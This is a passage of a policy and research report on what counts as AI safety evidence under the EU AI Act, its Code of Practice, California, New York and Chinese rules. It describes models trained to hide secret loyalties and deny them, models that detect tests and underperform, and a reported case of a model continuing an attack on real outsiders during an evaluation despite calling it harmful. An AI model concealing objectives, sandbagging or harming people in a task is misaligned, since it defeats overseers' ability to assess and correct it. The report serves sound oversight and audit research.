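# Mandated behavioral testing and the place of newer AI safety evidence

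## What counts as safety evidence for an AI model

Safety evidence for an AI model is information that bears on whether people can build, use or release the model without serious harm. Most of it comes from tests, in which someone gives the model questions, tasks or provocations and records what it does. Laws, codes of practice and companies' own policies increasingly require such tests for "frontier" models, the general-purpose systems at or near the state of the art. Researchers have also begun to produce other kinds of evidence, such as examinations of a model's internal computations and records of how its developer trained it. People disagree about whether rules built around tests allow for that evidence, and whether they should. They often misunderstand each other because "evidence", "access" and "accepted" each have several meanings.

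### Who produces it, who reads it, and for what decision

The developer produces most safety evidence because it has the model, the training data and the staff who worked on both. Outside evaluators add to it, including private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Before a release, they depend on the developer for time to test the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

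*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or a company, from verification, which checks whether a particular statement is true. The audits it proposes combine the two and rely on non-public information that the company shares with an independent third party.

Readers use safety evidence to make different decisions. A company's leadership decides whether to release a model or let its own employees use it. A regulator decides whether the company met its duties. Customers and insurers decide how far to rely on the product. The public mostly gets a summary. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and shortened or redacted ones to everybody else.

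Evidence that is good enough for one of these decisions may be useless for another, so readers need to know which decision a document is meant to support, and that is not always clear. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's published safety argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not tell whether the company had used the argument in deciding to deploy the model or had written it as a research exercise, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

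### Claims, arguments and evidence

One safety claim about a model is that it has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues without showing it in ordinary use or testing.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the practice to AI and divides each safety case into the standard three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

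Suppose a developer runs its model through ten thousand simulated office jobs and never catches it working against its instructions. The logs of those jobs are the evidence. Concluding that the model has no hidden objective also requires an argument, roughly that a model with one would have shown it in at least one of the jobs. This argument is easy to leave out, but making it is most of the difficulty in supporting an absence claim, a claim that a model lacks some property.

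In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. Because they trained the behavior in, any claim that it is absent is known to be false. They then used an automated program to provoke confessions, had another model rewrite those conversations so that they revealed nothing, and trained the models further on the result. The finished models still show the behavior but rarely admit to it. An evaluator who asked one of them about its loyalties could therefore record its denial accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion.

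Google DeepMind instead argued in its document that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by pursuing a hidden objective, which is easier to show than that the model has no such objective. The company reasoned that causing severe harm this way would require the model to have both top human-level stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and its tests on proxy tasks put the model below the level needed.

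One of the reviewers' objections, that severe harm does not require stealth, concerned the company's argument rather than its test scores. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The objection depends on what "severe" means. The company's document did not define the term, so the reviewers used their own definition, which starts at $1 billion in losses. Under that definition, a low stealth score supports a weaker conclusion than the one the document draws.

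### Four kinds of evidence

A behavioral evaluation assesses a model only by its outputs and actions. It may be a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring key), an agentic task (a multi-step job the model does with tools), or red-teaming (people or programs trying to make the model misbehave). To look for a hidden objective, a tester would build situations that give the model a chance to advance it and watch what the model does. The main limit, as *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) notes, is that a test can confirm that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

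An internal model audit examines a model's weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the values it computes while processing an input, to find out what the model represents or aims at. Such audits draw on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behavior. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that a person or another model can try to label. An auditor might then check whether features connected with a particular government are active in conversations unrelated to it. These methods are new, and in the comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, an automated investigator did best with tools that did not need access to the model's internals.

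A training record documents the data, rewards, stages and changes through which a developer made the model. It can help show whether a model has a hidden objective because it covers the process that would have caused one. With the record for an AuditBench model, a reader would settle that question in minutes, because the training files contain either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior or 40,000 documents that describe it. If a developer instilled a goal by accident, there would be no such file, and a reader would have to look for subtler signs, such as tasks in which the model earned reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists monitoring of the training environments and training data as part of its evidence.

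A propensity argument is a case, based on several kinds of evidence, that a model does or does not tend toward a harmful behavior. In a February 2026 sabotage risk report, Anthropic combined experience with earlier models, an analysis of the incentives training had given the model, behavioral findings, and reasons to think the model could not have undermined its own assessment. A safety case can include a propensity argument, but Google DeepMind's was based instead on the model's inability to carry out the harmful behavior.

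This report counts propensity arguments as a separate kind of evidence, even though they are made largely out of the other three, because a rule has to treat them differently from test scores. A regulator can compare a test score with a threshold, but a competent reader has to judge whether a propensity argument is persuasive.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when it is made to try. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical version of this idea, in which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A propensity is what a model tends to do in given circumstances, whatever else it could do.

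What a model can do may differ from what it tends to do. Grey and Segerie give the example of a model that can write malicious code when someone directs it to, but does not do so unprompted. A test of its coding skill would not reveal that tendency. A model can also consistently do worse than it is able to. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias, so it consistently produces a worse allocation than the best one it is capable of.

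The two also differ as quantities. In item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams, the chance of success on a task is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the sharpness of the transition and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much and too little can both cause failure, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

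$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the model succeeds, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, so both choose an option with a lower expected value.

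Propensities are awkward for rule-makers because the acceptable range shifts with the task, while a capability threshold can be a single number. The experiments behind the formula also covered tendencies much milder than secret loyalties: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a habit of making claims about things the model doesn't know.

"This model has no hidden objective" is a claim about propensity. Capability tests provide indirect evidence about it by indicating whether the model could conceal such an objective if it had one. Regulators have recognized the difference, at least in written guidance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the sources that recommend attention to propensities.

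### Levels of access

What an assessor can find out depends on the access the developer gives. The usual terms for this access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) added the one in the last row of this table.

| Access | What the assessor gets | Use in checking for a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Conversations, simulated tasks, red-teaming |
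| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words or some activations | Shows which answers the model came close to giving |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients in full, and the ability to retrain the model | Interpretability; retraining that draws out dormant behavior |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data and internal test results | Shows where such a goal could have come from |

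Brundage and colleagues extend the non-technical evidence to include interviews with staff and executives, board minutes, and records of who approved what. Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access rather than a level above it, because an auditor can have all of a model's weights without being able to read its training data, or read all the documents without ever querying the model.

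The boundaries between the levels are less settled than the table suggests. Brundage and colleagues classify access to the model's written-out reasoning as grey-box, while Charnock and colleagues classify it as black-box. Casper and colleagues consider retraining on custom data a white-box technique, but Charnock and colleagues consider it grey-box. Grey and Segerie use "white-box" to mean actually understanding a model's internals, which they consider impossible at present. A statement that evaluators "had grey-box access" therefore means little without a list of what they could do.

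Researchers disagree about which kind of access yields better evidence, but it is less controversial that an assessor's access limits how much confidence they can offer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adopts the auditing profession's principle that an auditor with less than a minimum level of access can give only "limited" assurance, not "reasonable" assurance.

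### What place a rule can give to evidence

A rule can "accept" a kind of evidence in three senses. In the weakest sense, a developer may submit the evidence and the reader may ignore it. In a stronger sense, producing the evidence fulfills part of the developer's duty to comply. In the strongest sense, the evidence can change the decision: a bad result stops or delays a release, or a good one permits something the rule would otherwise forbid.

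An internal audit for hidden objectives could appear in an appendix, satisfy a duty to assess the risk of losing control of the model, or give a regulator grounds to halt a release. An audit that counts toward compliance may still have no influence on the release decision. If the duty is only to run a test and report the result, the developer complies whatever the result is. The most influential tests are those in companies' own policies that a model must pass before development continues, which Grey and Segerie call "evaluation gates".

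Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 shows that safety evidence can take a lot of work and still have no formal weight. An internal team and METR both reviewed the report with access to material beyond the published text. Anthropic reports that both endorsed its assessment of the risk but doubted some of the reasoning. Yet Anthropic (2025) described the report as "not currently load-bearing" under its policy. This was because the company had already determined that the model fell below the AI research capability threshold at which it expected to need such a report, so the argument about the model's propensity was optional.

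Permissions can also go unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but did not, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

The dispute over mandated testing involves two questions. The first is whether mandates let developers submit internal audits, training records and propensity arguments, but don't let this evidence count toward compliance or change a decision. If so, that alone is not a fault, since an unreliable method should stay optional until it becomes reliable. The second is whether rules can give such evidence credit and influence without accepting claims that nobody outside the company can check.

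## What present rules accept as evidence

The European Union has the most detailed rules on how developers of advanced AI models should gather and report safety evidence. The AI Act, a binding regulation, states the duties briefly, and a voluntary Code of Practice turns them into specific measures. American states have mostly required developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. China sets question banks and pass rates.

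### Article 55 of the AI Act

Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models on the market. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a developer must evaluate such a model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and the evaluation must include adversarial testing (red-teaming). The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources, but the article names no method for doing so.

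An internal model audit does not fit easily under the duty to evaluate. It may reflect the state of the art, but there is little standardised protocol for it because researchers are still inventing the methods. It fits more easily under the duty to assess sources of risk, since a hidden objective would be such a source. The Act therefore allows developers to use internal audits, training records and propensity arguments, but red-teaming is the only method it requires.

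*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for meeting Article 55 in its chapter on safety and security. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and received more than 1,600 written submissions, by the European Commission's count. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the full text and a statement from the chairs, who assumed while drafting that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter.

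### What a developer gains by signing the Code

Article 55(2) gives a developer a presumption of conformity only if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The presumption means that regulators must treat the developer as compliant unless they can show otherwise. Commentators often say, incorrectly, that following the Code has the same effect. Until a harmonised standard exists, a developer may rely on the Code "to demonstrate compliance". A developer that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Commission's *Article 53* has parallel wording for the lighter duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

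If a developer follows the Code exactly and its model still turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can ask whether the developer's tests were good enough, without having to rebut a presumption of compliance. It took a similar position in July 2026 on a separate code about labelling AI-generated content, writing that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*.

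The safety chapter has its own presumption of compliance, but only in Measure 8.1, which covers who in the company is responsible for managing risk. A signatory that adopts a listed set of arrangements counts as having fulfilled that measure. The chapter has no equivalent list of tests that automatically satisfy the duty to evaluate a model.

Developers that sign the Code still have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code. Other developers have to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's in a gap analysis. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

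The gap analysis gives the Code some influence over companies that never signed it. Article 55(2) would allow a developer outside the Code to base most of its case on internal audits and training records, but the Commission would probably expect the developer to account for the tests it had left out. Few leading developers are outside the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety and security chapter a "minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations outside Europe too.

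### Which methods count as a model evaluation

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as its access to tools) and/or effects. Its examples are question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies (which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous), model organisms, simulations, and stand-in tests for classified material. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing for behavior that nobody predicted.

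Interpretability is not among the examples. The closest is model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a harmful property, as in AuditBench. Researchers can use them to learn whether an auditing method works or how a property arises, but they are only indirect evidence about the model the developer wants to release.

The Code's glossary defines a model evaluation broadly, as "a systemic risk assessment technique" for use at any stage of the assessment, so the examples do not settle what counts as one. An audit of a model's internals easily meets that definition. The quality standard is harder to meet, because evaluations in a full risk assessment must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary explains external validity as whether the results can stand in for the model's behavior outside the test, so an auditor who found a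 feature associated with deception would have to show what it predicts about the model's behavior in use.

Behavioral tests have to meet the same standard, and evaluation awareness is an obstacle for them. The drafters knew about this problem. They included a model that detects a test and underperforms in their definition of deception, and they require signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise that risk. They list fine-tuning (further training), better prompts, and changes to the model's computing time, rate limits, tools and surrounding software during the test. With all of these techniques, the tester still judges the model by its outputs.

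Over time, the phrase "state of the art" could give internal audits a larger role than a mention among the examples would. The glossary defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which goes beyond best practice, meaning what developers of these models generally accept as best. If interpretability became the leading way to look for hidden objectives, Measure 3.2 would require it without any change to the text. A developer may also use methods more innovative than the state of the art, because the glossary's definition of "appropriate" includes them. Measure 10.1 requires the developer to record why it chose such a method, as it must when it relies on best practice. Measure 7.6 lists a material improvement in evaluation methods among the possible reasons for updating a report already submitted.

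A recital adds that alternative means with equal or better results should be considered for wider adoption, but only the security measures have an explicit rule on substitution.

But somebody has to decide when a method has reached the forefront, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may not have had the capacity to do so when the Code came out. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs complained that it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the Office. They asked for a foresight unit and for 100 staff in the AI safety unit. Digital Policy Alert's summary of the Commission's approval of the Code that August mentions red-teaming, adversarial testing and simulations as the evaluations the Code highlights.

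### What decides whether a developer may release a model

A signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. To determine this under Measure 4.1, it sets measurable "risk tiers" for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must define the tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities, risk estimates or other metrics. A tier defined only by propensities, meaning what the model tends to do, would therefore breach the measure. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the tiers as based on capabilities, propensities, risk calculations or other metrics, which makes these sound interchangeable.

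The Code allows other criteria for risks that tiers do not suit, but not for the four risks it names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control differs from the other three because the Code attributes it partly to misalignment, deception and power-seeking, which are largely matters of propensity. A developer must still use the model's capabilities to measure how close it is to that risk.

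There is a reasonable case for relying on capability evidence. A model that cannot evade oversight will not do so, whatever its tendencies. Google DeepMind made roughly this argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability scores are also easier to check. But once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, its capability tier no longer shows whether it is trustworthy.

Other evidence can still influence the decision. The signatory must consider everything it gathered in its risk analysis, and it writes its own rules for turning tiers into a decision. A developer could commit to an internal audit for hidden objectives before releasing any model above a certain tier. Because signatories must implement the processes in their own frameworks, it would then have to carry out the audit, and a bad result could stop the release. No provision requires a developer to make that commitment.

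### What the developer reports about training

A signatory normally has to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time its model goes on the market. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. This is close to a safety case, and a propensity argument would fit well in it. The argument would also count toward compliance because the justification is mandatory, whereas Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 was not required.

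The Code requires much more detail about tests than about training. Measure 7.3 requires the developer to report all relevant evaluation results, explain how it ran and scored each test and how it got the model to perform at its best, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Measure 7.1 requires only a high-level description of the training method and data. A reader at the AI Office could compare a benchmark result with the samples, but a high-level description would be unlikely to reveal that training had rewarded the model for cheating.

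Measure 3.1 lists reviews of training data among eight optional ways to gather background information on a risk. Its example is a search for signs that somebody has poisoned or tampered with the data. Such a review could easily miss a goal that the model learned from the developer's own rewards. The Code also classes these reviews as "model-independent information", which is a strange category for the data used to train a particular model.

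Developers keep fuller records under the Code's separate transparency chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute, the chapter includes a form for documenting the training method, the reasons for the design, and the sources and curation of the data. The AI Office can ask to see the form. A signatory may refer to information it has already submitted in its Model Report, but it does not have to use those records to justify releasing the model.

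### Relief that depends on benchmark scores

Under Appendix 2.2, what a signatory has to do depends partly on test scores. A signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model on a given risk. It then does not have to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk or give outsiders free access to study the model after release. If the model qualifies on every risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

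To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, or only negligibly higher, on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. Small increases are acceptable if they do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for harm to happen, and know of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

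This saves effort on models that are probably no more dangerous than ones already in use. But the developer cannot substitute a clean internal audit for a low enough score. In this part of the Code, internal evidence mostly works against the developer, because an audit that revealed a dangerous new tendency would create a known difference and end the relief. A developer that never ran the audit would not know of the difference, although other reasonable grounds for concern would still disqualify the model.

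### Access to the model's internals

The Code comes closest to internal evidence in Appendix 3.4, which covers the resources evaluation teams need. Signatories must give these teams adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores from which a model picks its next word) and written-out reasoning, as well as a version with the fewest safeguards. The teams should also get relevant training data where the risk and the method call for it. Appendix 3.5 extends all of this to independent external evaluators.

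A lot depends on the phrase "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a developer cannot properly refuse access just because it is inconvenient. But it can point out that running a benchmark doesn't require activations, and it must consider the security risks of deeper access. An evaluator who planned only behavioral tests would therefore have little claim to activations. Proposing an internal audit would make the claim much stronger, but the developer chooses the evaluator and could pick one with less demanding plans.

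The access terms are narrower after release. Measure 3.5 gives outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written-out reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards, but it does not mention activations or gradients.

Appendix 3.4 also gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, far longer than Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A signatory that searches early and still fails to appoint a qualified external evaluator may go ahead without one, provided it allows for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

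### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. It describes one set of requests about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published the summaries of training content that the Act requires. Those summaries are training records of a sort, but they are largely meant to let copyright holders find out whether developers used their work, so they are weak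 evidence about a model's tendencies.

If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission could in principle use this power to commission an internal audit that the developer had chosen not to do.

In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Incidents are another source of evidence under the Code. Signatories must investigate the causes of serious incidents and submit an analysis of the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to those outputs. Examining the model's internals could help with this analysis, but the Code does not require it.

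Official guidance could settle some of the open wording. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment on responsibility for risk according to its wording, context and purpose. Interpreting Appendix 3.4 the same way would probably favour an evaluator who wanted access to activations, since the Code's recitals call for interpretation in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office has also said it will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027.

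### American and Chinese rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. The statute prescribes no tests. A developer could base its assessments on internal audits, and its framework could give those audits real influence by making release conditional on them. As in the EU, the role of evidence about capabilities is more secure, because the framework must explain the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

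New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. Two California bills concern who would do the checking. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself in court. These bodies would largely choose their own methods, so they could adopt new kinds of evidence without waiting for legislation. AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors.

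Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

China's security standard for generative AI is much more prescriptive. The version that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 requires a provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Separate banks test whether the model refuses questions it should refuse and answers questions it should not refuse. The assessors also read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% of them must be free of prohibited content.

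China's rules give training data more weight than the EU's safety chapter does, because a bad sample means failing the assessment. But the Chinese standard mainly covers illegal and harmful content, from incitement to discrimination, so a model could pass every part of it and still have a hidden objective.

| Rule | Tests named | Internal evidence named | Training records asked for | Who checks | Can other evidence substitute? |
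|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing | None | None in this article | The Commission, through the AI Office | Yes, if the Commission finds the alternative adequate |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Benchmarks, agentic tasks, red-teaming, uplift studies, simulations, model organisms | No method; access to activations and gradients "as appropriate" | High-level description; optional data review | AI Office; external evaluators, with exceptions | For evaluation methods, yes; for capability tiers on the four named risks and the benchmark condition, no |
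| California SB 53 | None | None | None | Mainly the developer; the attorney general enforces | The developer chooses its methods |
| China's security standard | Question banks with pass rates | None | Sampled data with pass rates; records of sources | The provider or a hired assessor, then the regulator | No |

### An inventory of 21 instruments

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) covers a wider range of rules. It reviews 17 laws, codes and guidelines from after 2019 and adds 4 entries for comparison, including companies' own safety policies and SB 1047, the stricter predecessor to SB 53 that California's governor vetoed.

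For each instrument $i$, the paper records what the instrument explicitly requires, what that requirement assumes about the model, what evidence the instrument accepts, and what level of access that evidence implies, $A_i$. It compares $A_i$ with $V_i$, the highest level of access that outside evaluators such as METR and the UK institute routinely get under voluntary agreements. An instrument's row is green if $V_i \geq A_i$, amber if $V_i$ falls short but secure access arrangements could close the gap, and red if evaluators do not have the necessary access at scale.

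Nine of the 21 rows list behavioral access alone, and five more list only behavioral access and documents. Sixteen rows are amber and three are red. Singapore's AI Verify testing framework is partly green because it mostly concerns properties that tests can measure well, such as robustness and bias.

Only the access column bears on what the rules accept. The colours show whether an outsider could check the underlying claim, which is a separate question, so a developer can comply fully with a law whose row is red.

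Seth and Sankarapu tested how much their result depended on debatable choices. When they changed the five most contestable amber rows to green for the claims that tests can support, they still found a gap on at least one type of claim in 17 of the 21 rows. This check offers limited reassurance because they had compared only four rows with the primary legal text (Article 55, SB 53, AI Verify and China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI) and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest.

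The entry for the EU Code, one of the unchecked rows, is wrong or at least incomplete. It lists only behavioral access and omits the activations, gradients and training data in Appendix 3.4. It also cites a provision "II.1", a number that does not appear in the final safety chapter, so the entry may be based on a draft or a summary of one.

The paper's SB 53 row has problems even though it was checked. The paper treats the statute as requiring developers to show the absence of hidden objectives, but that requirement is the paper's own inference about what the law assumes. It also says the legislature dropped civil penalties, whereas SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Finally, it codes SB 53 and Article 55 at the same level of access but colours one red and the other amber, a difference its formula does not explain.

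Correcting the Code's row would widen the gap they describe, because the Code would then assume more access than outside evaluators usually get. It would also change the account of what the EU accepts, since evaluators there may use internal evidence and can ask for the access to produce it.

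## What behavioral tests can and cannot establish

The rules in force rely mostly on behavioral evaluation, and for some claims no better method exists. If a model finds and exploits a flaw in a program under conditions others can repeat, it has that capability, even if nobody understands its internals. Tests also measure bias well. An employer who wants a model to sort job applications can give it thousands of pairs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results.

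*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 of them highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were so close together that small differences told a reader little. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Under Appendix 2.2 of the EU Code, a developer qualifies for relief partly by showing that a new model scores no higher than an old one. Scores from a saturated benchmark are weak evidence for this purpose, because two quite different models can get the same score.

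### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a tester puts a model through $n$ independent trials and it never fails. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a model that fails rarely could have had a lucky run. Statisticians therefore look for the highest failure rate $p$ that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

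If a model shows no failures in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. That rate would mean about 1,000 failures in a million similar uses, which may be tolerable in a model that drafts emails but disastrous in one that runs a hospital's servers.

The trials also have to be independent, and in AI testing they often aren't. If a tester writes 100 scenarios and runs each one 30 times, but the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the effective number of trials is closer to 100 than 3,000. The bound then rises to about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million. It rises further if the grading program misses failures, doubling if the program catches only half of them.

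Running more trials makes a test more likely to catch a failure, but even a large test will probably miss a very rare one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

This arithmetic applies only to uses similar to those tested, and even a small change can make a use too different. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real outsiders during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the situation in simulation with seven models. They let each model continue the task and separately asked it about the same situation. Six of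 the seven frequently continued the attack, even though they had said when asked that it would harm real people. Those six would have done well on a safety test made up of questions.

### Why a clean record may not count against a hidden objective

Failure rates concern what a model does. An absence claim, such as "this model has no hidden objective", concerns what the model is like, and Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioral tests cannot verify it. Their argument has three premises, the last of which they leave unstated:

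1. A behavioral evaluation yields a record of the model's outputs and actions during the test, and nothing more.
2. A model that conceals a hidden objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.
3. A record favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second.

If all three hold, a clean record is no evidence against a concealed objective. Bayes' rule expresses this as

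$$\frac{P(\text{none} \mid \text{clean})}{P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{clean})} = \frac{P(\text{none})}{P(\text{hidden})} \times \frac{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{none})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{hidden})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If both kinds of model are certain to pass, it equals one and the odds do not change. Someone who put the chance of a hidden objective at 10% before the tests should still put it at 10% afterwards, no matter how many tests were run.

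Premise 2 is the weak point, because it describes a model that conceals perfectly. A real model with a hidden objective might slip up. Let $c$ be the probability that such a model conceals its objective in every test of a given kind, and suppose that a model without perfect concealment gives itself away in each trial with probability $q$. Then

$$P(\text{clean} \mid \text{hidden}) = c + (1-c)(1-q)^n.$$

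As the number of trials grows, the second term approaches zero and the likelihood ratio approaches $1/c$. If $c$ is 0.2, the ratio levels off at 5, and the 10% suspicion falls to about 2%. More testing of the same kind cannot lower it further. Clean tests are therefore some evidence of absence, but $c$ limits how much, and the tests do not measure $c$. In the failure-rate calculation, by contrast, more trials always tightened the bound.

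The formula also applies to an internal model audit, where $c$ is the chance that the objective leaves no trace the auditor would recognise. An audit helps to the extent that it catches models the tests miss.

### Fragile assurance

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not justify inferring the claim. A fragile claim may well be true, but they complain that readers routinely treat such claims as better supported than they are.

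| Claim | Behavioral evidence | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or robustness | Sufficient | Not needed |
| A capability is present | Sufficient | Not needed |
| No hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| No deception | Insufficient | Needed |

The table has no row for the absence of a dangerous capability, the claim release decisions most often depend on. The paper does not settle whether tests can support this claim. Its main thesis lists "bounded catastrophic capability" among the claims that tests cannot support, but the paper also accepts tests for "narrow capability bounds" without defining "narrow".

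One reply to the paper is that regulators of aircraft and medical devices have long accepted tests as part of a probabilistic case for safety. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions the products will meet. A wing also bends on a test rig as it would in flight, whereas growing evidence suggests that testing an AI model changes the result.

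### Evaluation awareness

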